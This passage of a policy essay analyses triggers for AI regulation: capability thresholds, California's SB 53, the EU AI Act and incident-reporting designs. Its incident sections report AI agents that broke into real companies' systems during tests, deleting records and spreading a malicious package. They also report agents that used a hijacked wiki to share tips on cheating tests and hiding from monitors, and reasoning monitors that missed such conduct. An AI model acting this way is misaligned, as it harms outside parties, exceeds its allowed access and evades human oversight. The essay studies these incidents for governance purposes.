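In its revision, OpenAI also moved some other dangers to a list of research topics with no "High" or "Critical" levels. It moved nuclear weapons there partly because much of the information needed to study the danger is classified. It moved long-range autonomy, previously part of a tracked category, because its understanding of the threat wasn't "sufficiently mature". Ten months later the company said its misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, for which it had neither a threshold nor a robust test.

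The same revision also widened coverage by introducing safeguards for models that OpenAI uses internally. The earlier framework had only one sentence on misalignment, and the protection disputed in February hadn't existed two years before.

### The pressure to find nothing

Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, later said that its original promise to pause development had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the company both wrote the trigger and decided when it was met, and Karnofsky thought the consequences of a positive finding made it harder to judge the systems honestly.

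Requiring a stricter response when a threshold is crossed doesn't always make a rule that a company applies to itself more protective. If a positive finding would stop development while competitors carried on, the people who interpret the test results have a strong reason to treat unclear results as negative.

Version 3.0 dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Kaplan told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI thought being honest about such constraints was, on balance, better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

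Anthropic had also written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, this legally binding document sets risk levels without attaching firm safeguards to them, while the more detailed scaling policy remains voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, its own document for California and EU law. It overlaps in scope with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says also covers practices beyond what the law requires. Anyone filing another complaint like the Midas Project's might first have to show that the broken promise was in the legal document.

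Later versions of Anthropic's policy also changed the triggers. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, since abilities can change a great deal between releases. In February OpenAI wasn't sure whether its best hacking model had reached the "High" level, and by September it had a model at "Critical".

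On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unlike the old promise, this covers release rather than development. The pause shows that a company may act without a binding promise, but outsiders can't count on a voluntary decision as they could, at least in principle, count on a rule.

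### When a rival does less

OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that reducing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. A joint test, in which every condition must be met, helps the public here because each condition makes it harder for OpenAI to relax its safeguards.

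The last condition may offer little protection. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition, so the most careless developer sets the minimum. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

A rival's behaviour can affect the outcome in a second way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the protections on them. Because that provision doesn't require a public announcement, a company could conclude that weaker safeguards were sufficient without saying it had lowered them. Anthropic's current policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

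The argument for such clauses is sensible. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from an unprotected model, one company's safeguards prevent little harm and still inconvenience its users. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a rival's careless release doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to run a misaligned model on its own computers.

### The case for quick revision

Companies can correct a bad trigger much faster than a legislature can. Canada's federal definition of technological change has stayed largely the same since 1972, while OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between late April and early July 2026. When AI capabilities change this quickly, a rule that takes years to amend may be out of date for most of the time it is in force.

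The same speed lets a company narrow a rule just when it becomes inconvenient, and the record contains changes in both directions.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds misalignment safeguards for internal use | Wider |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion and stops tracking nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy | Narrower |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stronger safeguards as a precaution | Wider in practice |
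| 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Wider |
| February 2026 | OpenAI says its misalignment safeguards also require long-range autonomy | Narrower |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Weaker response |
| August 2026 | OpenAI expands monitoring of training and testing | Wider |

These are only the prominent changes, so their totals mean little, but their timing is more informative. OpenAI removed persuasion in a general revision, with published criteria that anyone could criticise. It announced its narrower reading of the misalignment clause in the same document that introduced the model the clause would have affected. A general revision could still be mistaken, but a new reading announced alongside the affected model is much harder to tell apart from an excuse, even if OpenAI was sincere.

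AI companies have also revised their practices quickly more often than their written policies. OpenAI changed its practice within weeks. It promised in February 2026 to clarify the disputed misalignment clause, but the April 2025 text still seems to be the current version.

A company could still tighten its rules immediately but give public notice before loosening one, as employers must before a technological change. Critics would then have time to object before a model was released under the looser rule. The Midas Project made a more modest argument, that if the clause was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

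In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, publication and dispute resolution. These assessors could have supplied some of the evidence on autonomy that was missing in February, but they would resemble arbitrators only if they had the authority to decide what a disputed clause means and bind OpenAI to that decision.

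## Harmful incidents that set off no threshold

AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers several times in 2026. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that no American law required developers to disclose such incidents. SB 53 had been in force since January, and its opening findings mention both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. The models were probably large enough to exceed its compute threshold, but the break-ins did not meet other parts of the trigger.

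### Break-ins during hacking tests

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, from January. In all four, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

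One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Another attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third stopped when it identified its environment as real. The fourth broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort the task.

At first Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had explained away considerable evidence that they were not, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

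Capability thresholds did little to prevent this, because the developers were running these exercises to measure the models' capabilities. To get an accurate result, Anthropic left off the safeguards its released models have, which is standard in such tests. OpenAI had done the same before its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic was not surprised by the models' skill, but its pre-release checks had not shown how readily the models would use that skill against a real target.

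The Australian case was smaller. In June an OpenAI model researching public healthcare costs got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) says that, by OpenAI's account, the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither side had evidence of access to patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators had not confirmed. He complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

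### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
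- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first and third don't apply to the break-ins, because nobody was hurt. The second requires a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The break-ins seem to be the kind of event it covers, an unsupervised cyberattack, but they fall short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. "Property" includes intangible property, so deleted records might count, but there is no sign that the losses came close to $1 billion.

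The fourth kind is less clear. The law excludes only deception that happens within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer. The exclusion also appears in only one of the four categories. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further than the text when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

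Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done, so its incidents probably fall outside this category. OpenAI had a stronger candidate, in which its agents took over a dormant German programming wiki and used it as a message board for about two months. Nolan reports that they exchanged tips for cheating on tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The episode would still qualify only if OpenAI concluded that it materially increased catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. He is probably right about the break-ins, but whether the laws cover the wiki episode is debatable.

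SB 53 has some bearing on events like these because it requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from using its own models internally. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. Unlike the EU's rules, these duties apply whether or not the developer has released the model. But these summaries are a poor substitute for a prompt report that something has gone wrong.

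New York's legislature originally chose wording that fits the break-ins better. Developers would have had to report safety incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm. The state then rewrote the law, which now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York will give developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline won't apply to incidents outside the definition.

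Removing the size condition could produce far too many reports. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Closer review found only the same four incidents of that severity. A duty to report every unexpected contact with the internet would be useless, but a duty to report serious unauthorised access to someone else's system would have produced four reports from that search.

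### The EU's exemption for research

The EU AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that nobody has placed on the market or put into service (MLex, 2026). Some lawyers therefore argue that it does not cover the break-ins. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation". Such laws usually start to apply when a company supplies the product.

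OpenAI could make this argument about Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

In this case, though, the system accidentally escaped its test environment and reached a real company, Hugging Face. The Act's exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape fits the Act's definition of such testing badly. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. This describes a planned trial, such as a firm trying out a hiring tool.

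The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On this view, a company that failed to assess the risk of running the test could have broken the law before any break-in.

Both readings have awkward results. If duties begin only at release, they would never apply to Anthropic's internal research model, although it was about as capable as Mythos 5, which the company released. Two similar break-ins would then have different legal consequences depending on whether the company had chosen to release the model. If duties begin with pre-training, the exemption for testing seems to have very little effect for the largest models.

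The Commission hasn't yet tested its reading in a formal case. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces the Act, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to Euronews. The Commission also convened its panel of scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission most recently said publicly that it had only requested information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

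### A definition written for finished products

If the Act applies, a provider must report "serious incidents". The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

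An AI system is a finished product, such as software that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a component of such products, but Article 55 uses the same term, "serious incident", when it sets out the duties of companies that make the models. People can usually tell when hospital software malfunctions because it has a definite purpose. It is harder to tell with a general model, which has no single purpose, and the models in the hacking tests were following an instruction to hack. The company that built the model may also never hear that a patient was harmed, because the hospital and the software supplier would find out first.

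The definition also depends on results, so it leaves out alarming behaviour that hurts nobody. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web noted that the German wiki incident fitted neither category well, since nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway. The Commission confirmed receiving it but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Act's general requirement to report "without undue delay".

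In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report and that OpenAI didn't submit one. OpenAI did report the other incident, although it was hard to classify.

### A chatbot and an image generator

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had drawn her son into an intimate and sexualised relationship with a chatbot and had not protected him when he talked about killing himself. Other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims about the app's design. The company and several families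 agreed to settle in January 2026.

Today's compute thresholds would almost certainly not have covered that chatbot in California, since no known model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP even at the end of 2024. Changing the figure wouldn't help much, because the alleged danger lay in the product. A chatbot doesn't need to be very capable to harm a lonely child who talks to it for hours every day. The risk depends more on who can use it, how it presents itself and what it does when a user mentions suicide.

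Company capability thresholds don't cover this case either, because the persuasion thresholds that OpenAI dropped and Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation both concern large-scale effects.

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised pictures, and Grok posted many of the results in public. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, while this was happening. The law probably applied to xAI, because its main Grok models had probably taken more than the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, and making such images isn't one of the three events it lists.

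Capability thresholds are unlikely to cover this harm while companies reserve them for new and extreme dangers. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm wasn't possible with the tools of about 2021, and apps that undressed people in photographs existed by 2019. xAI's framework focused on loss of control and on misuse for weapons or cyberattacks.

The table applies SB 53's conditions to all four cases, as if the law had been in force throughout.

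| Condition | Anthropic's break-ins | Medicare portal | Character.AI death | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably | Probably | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| Event | Cyberattack without human oversight | Arguably the same | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Size | No deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion | No known injury or large loss | One death | Unclear whether psychological harm counts as injury |
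| Cause | The model's actions | The model's actions | Disputed in court | The model, at users' request |
| Who decided what to do | Anthropic, which published a report | OpenAI, which notified Australia after 84 days | The courts, until the settlement | Regulators, using other laws |

None of the law's exemptions clearly applies to any of these incidents. The break-ins were the right kind of event but caused no injury. The Character.AI case involved a death, and a single death is enough for a loss-of-control incident, but the complaint was mostly about the design of the company's service rather than a model escaping control. A test that requires both the right kind of event and a sufficient harm can miss both cases, even though each meets one of the requirements.

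### On purpose, by mistake or too late

Legislators left out the chatbot and image harms on purpose. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, contrasts New York's law with the many state AI laws that deal with bias or discrimination. California passed a separate law on companion chatbots within weeks of SB 53, so its legislators knew about the problem. Defenders of SB 53 can answer criticism over Character.AI by saying that thresholds for catastrophe were never meant for everyday harms. A law doesn't fail because it leaves out harms it wasn't written to prevent, and adding every harm to SB 53 would have made it much harder to pass and enforce.

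This reply is convincing for chatbots and images, as long as some other law deals with them, but it is much weaker for the break-ins. According to SB 53's findings, prompt reports keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a model that attacks a real company without human direction is surely such a risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* likewise lists cyber offence and loss of control among the dangers that the EU's rules address. These harms were within the purpose of both laws, but California's definition of an incident did not cover them, and the EU's may not have either.

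The California omission was partly deliberate, however. The legislature had amended the bill so that some incidents became reportable only if harm resulted, and KQED reports that Governor Newsom signed it only after lawmakers had softened it to overcome industry resistance. The bill includes a finding that incident reports help to monitor effects "post-deployment", which suggests that at least some drafters had released models in mind. A legislature can want to learn about emerging risks and still accept a definition that excludes many of them to get the bill passed.

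It was probably a bad compromise. A high casualty figure makes sense as a trigger for heavy duties or penalties, but much less as a trigger for reporting. Catastrophes are so rare that regulators have to learn mainly from smaller failures. If they hear about an escape only after it has killed or injured someone, they lose most of the chance to prevent the next one.

On the Commission's reading of the Act, a rule covered the RubyGems incident, but OpenAI didn't file the report, so better wording wouldn't have helped. The notice to Australia about the Medicare breach was late in the ordinary sense, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules clearly set a deadline for it. Deadlines that run from discovery can also allow reports long after the event. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January and the company found it in August, so a report within 15 days of discovery would have been on time,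 even though it came about seven months after the break-in.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases can't show how often models break into outside systems, because companies choose much of what they look for and disclose. After the Hugging Face incident, KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had similar incidents even though they had reported none. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test.

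The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the January break-in. Anthropic came across the transcripts it had missed while preparing material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and might have looked safer than Anthropic.

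Some of the worst behaviour may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as not real. Outside researchers found the German wiki, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder in its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

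Developers can also limit what investigators see. OpenAI set the terms when it brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nolan, the researchers had a few days on site and could examine only about a week of events, which left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. Anthropic gave METR broader terms, with an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information.

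Mandatory reports would reduce this problem for regulators but not necessarily for anyone else. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public might never see them.

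## Broader triggers in AI law and policy

Researchers could count the results of some of labour law's broader triggers, such as British Columbia's 1973 law and the powers of German works councils. AI law has almost nothing comparable. Some of the broader designs now proposed for AI have been used in other fields for decades, while others have never been put into practice.

| Design | What sets off the duty | Record so far |
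|---|---|---|
| General duty | Unfair, deceptive or careless conduct | Long use in other industries; major AI cases still open |
| Escalation rules | A listed event, a group of related incidents or a near miss | Long use in health, aviation and finance; mostly untried in AI law |
| Open-ended risk search | Providing one of the largest models in the EU | In force, but too new to judge |
| Company-based rule | A company's spending on AI | Common in banking and insurance; mainly a proposal for AI |
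| Use-based rule | What people use the AI for | Many bills, few laws |
| Repairs to a proxy | Varies | Common, with mixed or unmeasured results |

### General duties

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, whatever technology a company uses. It began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In October, a spokesperson confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards. Curi's source said the agency also planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products.

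The FTC didn't have to show that a model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP or that anyone had died, so it could ask about incidents that SB 53's definition leaves out. Break-ins still fit consumer protection law awkwardly, because the victims were mostly outside organisations rather than customers. The request for marketing materials may offer a way round this, since the FTC could treat advertising as deceptive if a company called its models safe while it knew of serious incidents.

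General law also applies to everyday harms that catastrophe thresholds don't cover. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI didn't depend on an AI threshold either, but the settlement came almost two years after her son's death. Neither the FTC inquiry nor the states' case seems to have produced a ruling yet.

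*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no law requires developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is slightly overstated, because American tort law already imposes a general duty of reasonable care, but courts usually enforce that duty only after someone is hurt. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have written a similar duty into statute for developers of the largest models and let the attorney general seek damages.

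### Events that companies must report

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one.

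The task force's demand has no compute threshold and no minimum harm, so it would cover the visa applications, the Medicare breach and all four of Anthropic's break-ins. But it doesn't define an incident, so if Anthropic took it literally, the company would have little idea how many of its 9.2 million flagged transcripts to send. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the demand didn't explain how the government would enforce it.

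Within a week the task force had asked a Pentagon undersecretary to design a reporting process, and three agencies had published voluntary practices. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a weak source because it is a page on a software vendor's site. But Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies decide how, when and what to report.

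Existing laws leave gaps too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

Other fields have worked out in more detail which events to escalate to a higher authority. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) draws on three of their methods. One is a list of events that people must always report. Under the World Health Organization's rules, for example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. An AI list could include the theft of a model's weights. The developer may discover the theft but never learn what the thief did with the model, so a rule that requires confirmed harm may never apply.

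Another method is to count related incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to assess the combined effects of computer failures that share a root cause. Its thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in costs. A similar provision in SB 53 would settle whether sixty deaths in sixty towns from the same flaw count as one incident.

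Aviation adds near misses. International rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, which gives crews less reason to hide them.

Gomez and colleagues combined these methods in a framework with eight criteria and applied it to ten AI incidents. Five warranted full escalation, two a lower-level alert and three no action. Grok's sexualised images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, qualified for escalation only because the framework counted them together. Even counted together, they did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, and neither did a case about chatbots and mental health. Both scored one level lower in several categories, and the framework had no rule for adding those scores, so the decision to escalate must have rested partly on judgement.

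The framework also tests first whether AI helped cause the incident. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin failed this test because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Testing for causation first can exclude the uncertain cases for which early warning is most useful.

Some harms never become an incident. OpenAI has said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by the existence of such users would always apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which monitor fraud losses and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance.

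Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and 7,000 of them, or 0.07%, show these signs. If the tolerance is a 20% rise in the rate, the company must report when the number reaches 8,400. But if its user base doubles and the rate stays the same, 14,000 people show the signs and the company has nothing to report. The original 7,000 also count as normal under a tolerance, so the rule would need a fixed upper limit too.

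Gomez and colleagues describe the methods from other fields as tested, and some have been in use for decades. But they give no figures on how much harm those methods prevented, and their own test was a paper exercise in which they applied criteria they had designed.

### Searching for unnamed risks

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign the code must check for these and also search for other systemic risks from their models, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A company could therefore have to examine whether its chatbot makes large numbers of people emotionally dependent, even though that harm isn't on the list. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, excludes any danger that fails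 one of its five criteria.

The search applies only to models the EU classes as having systemic risk, so a small model usually gets no search, however many people use it. The company also conducts the search itself and has the same incentive to find nothing that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. An open-ended search also has no obvious end point, so a cautious company could spend far more on it than a careless one.

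The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and no company seems to have published an example of a serious danger that it found this way and would have missed with a fixed list.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Dean Ball criticised compute thresholds in 2024 and helped propose an alternative the following year. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would cover everything risky the company does, whatever the size of a particular model.

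Such a rule would cover OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ FLOP but outperformed many larger models at programming. It would also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, for example, or run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than separately.

A company-based trigger also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, such as the one over Google's Deep Think update. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in whatever it was training, storing or running, so it couldn't avoid reporting by calling a model an update.

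A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, fairly convincingly, that courts already know how to treat nominally separate businesses as one, and that so few companies spend this much that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to small developers.

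That problem has begun to appear. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. A $1 billion spending threshold would not cover a criminal who built such a worm. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites the experiment in arguing for independent incident reporting that goes beyond the largest developers.

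American law has long regulated banks and insurers partly by their size, but Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no measurements of how well this worked. They describe their AI proposal as exploratory. SB 53 is already a partial version of that proposal because it has a revenue threshold, but it also keeps the compute threshold.

### Rules for uses and effects

European rules on genetically modified crops show how regulating a technology can encourage people to switch methods. The rules targeted crops made with recombinant DNA, a way of inserting chosen genes. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes, and obtained commercially useful crops that the rules didn't cover. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that these crops may be as risky or riskier. They argue that AI rules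 should generally depend on what people do with a system and what happens as a result.

A technology-neutral rule on hiring decisions could cover a small model, a large one and an ordinary spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues would allow technical proxies such as compute only if such a rule is impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. This is a joint test, but it restrains the lawmaker who wants to use a proxy. A threshold aimed at biological weapons could reasonably pass it, because waiting for an attack would be unacceptable.

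Wang and colleagues also recommend tracing the steps from intention to harm. Someone making a biological weapon has to turn a design into a live organism, grow it, test it and release it. A government can therefore require sellers to screen orders for dangerous biological materials. That safeguard works whether the buyer got advice from a large model, a small one or a textbook.

Use-based rules can be expensive because so many people use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business could have needed this paperwork just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. The Texas legislature stopped actively considering the bill in March 2025. Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination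 in 2024 but delayed it until at least June 2026, so supporters have little experience to cite.

Even a clearly stated effect can be hard to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which can't be satisfied at the same time. They think an intervention is likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it, though they offer this as a principle for policymakers, not a measured result.

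Precision about the harm doesn't require precision about the technology, however, as ProPublica's promise about digital replicas shows.

### Repairing a proxy

Lawmakers who keep a proxy can add a clause that states the rule's purpose and tells courts to interpret the rest accordingly. A clause saying that the aim was to protect workers from sudden changes to their jobs might have helped the union in the phantom codes case. Such a clause would help less when a harm falls plainly outside the rule's wording, as with the songs on a hard drive. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses but acknowledges "little empirical evidence for or against" their effectiveness. It supports them with court decisions that relied on such clauses, but those decisions don't show how often a clause makes no difference.

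Scheduled reviews force someone to check whether a proxy still works. In the United States, agencies often treat these reviews as a formality, although according to the article they often work well in other countries. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

Reviewers may also hear more about rules that cover too much than about rules that cover too little. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered ordinary cars with features such as automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature replaced the law. Carmakers had an obvious interest in that correction, but people whom a rule fails to protect may not know the rule exists.

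Fast updating has worked better, but only for some problems. When the US government closed the gap that Nvidia had used to sell its A800 and H800 chips, it waived the usual 30-day wait and put the new rule into effect within a week of announcing it. The Commerce Secretary said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but the government had taken a year to respond to the A800 and H800.

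Updating a threshold doesn't help if what it measures no longer tracks the risk. By the late 1990s, people could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the US government kept limiting exports by the speed of a single machine until 2006. A relative compute threshold, which rises with the largest training runs, would have the same weakness if small models working together became more dangerous than one large model.

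### One trigger written two ways

President Biden's revoked order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An effect-based version might require a company to report within 15 days of learning that, during the past 12 months, its product:

- contributed to a death or serious injury
- caused the same kind of lesser harm to at least 100 people, counting together cases with the same source

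Either condition would be enough. The rewrite doesn't mention AI or compute, but it can't leave out cause completely, because the law has to assign the duty to someone. An employer that ends 50 jobs knows it did so, but a company that sells software may have to work out whether its product contributed to an injury.

A small company could train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, one two-thousandth of the compute threshold. Pharmacies might then use it to send dosing instructions to 2 million patients a year. If one message in 200 were wrong, 10,000 patients would get bad instructions. If a tenth of them followed the instructions, 1,000 would take the wrong dose, and if 3% of those became seriously ill, 30 people across the country would go to hospital.

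The compute version never applies, while the effect version applies as soon as the company learns that a message has made one patient seriously ill. If the 30 cases are spread evenly over the year, one occurs about every 12 days. But if pharmacies tell the company about only one case in ten, it hears of three in the year, or one every four months, and about 10 patients will have gone to hospital before it has to report anything. The second condition could apply earlier, since 100 patients will have taken the wrong dose within about five weeks, but only if someone tells the company about them.

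Both versions look different when applied to other cases.

| Case | Compute version | Effect version |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy model | Never applies | Applies once the company learns of enough harm |
| Very large model that could help make a weapon but hasn't | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Very large harmless model | Applies unnecessarily | Doesn't apply |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Probably covers the models, but not because of the break-ins | Doesn't apply, unless the intrusions harmed at least 100 people |
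| Navigation app that contributes to a serious car crash | Doesn't apply | Applies |

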